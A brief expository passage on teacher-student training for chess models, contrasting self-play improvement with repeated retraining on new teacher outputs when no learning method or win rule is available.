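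In chess, the student doesn't need to imitate the teacher's learning. Developers could train it on the teacher's final games and then let it keep learning by self-play. If the teacher's learning method were secret, or if the field had no rule to decide who had won, developers would probably have to keep collecting new outputs from the teacher, and the student would improve only when they retrained it.
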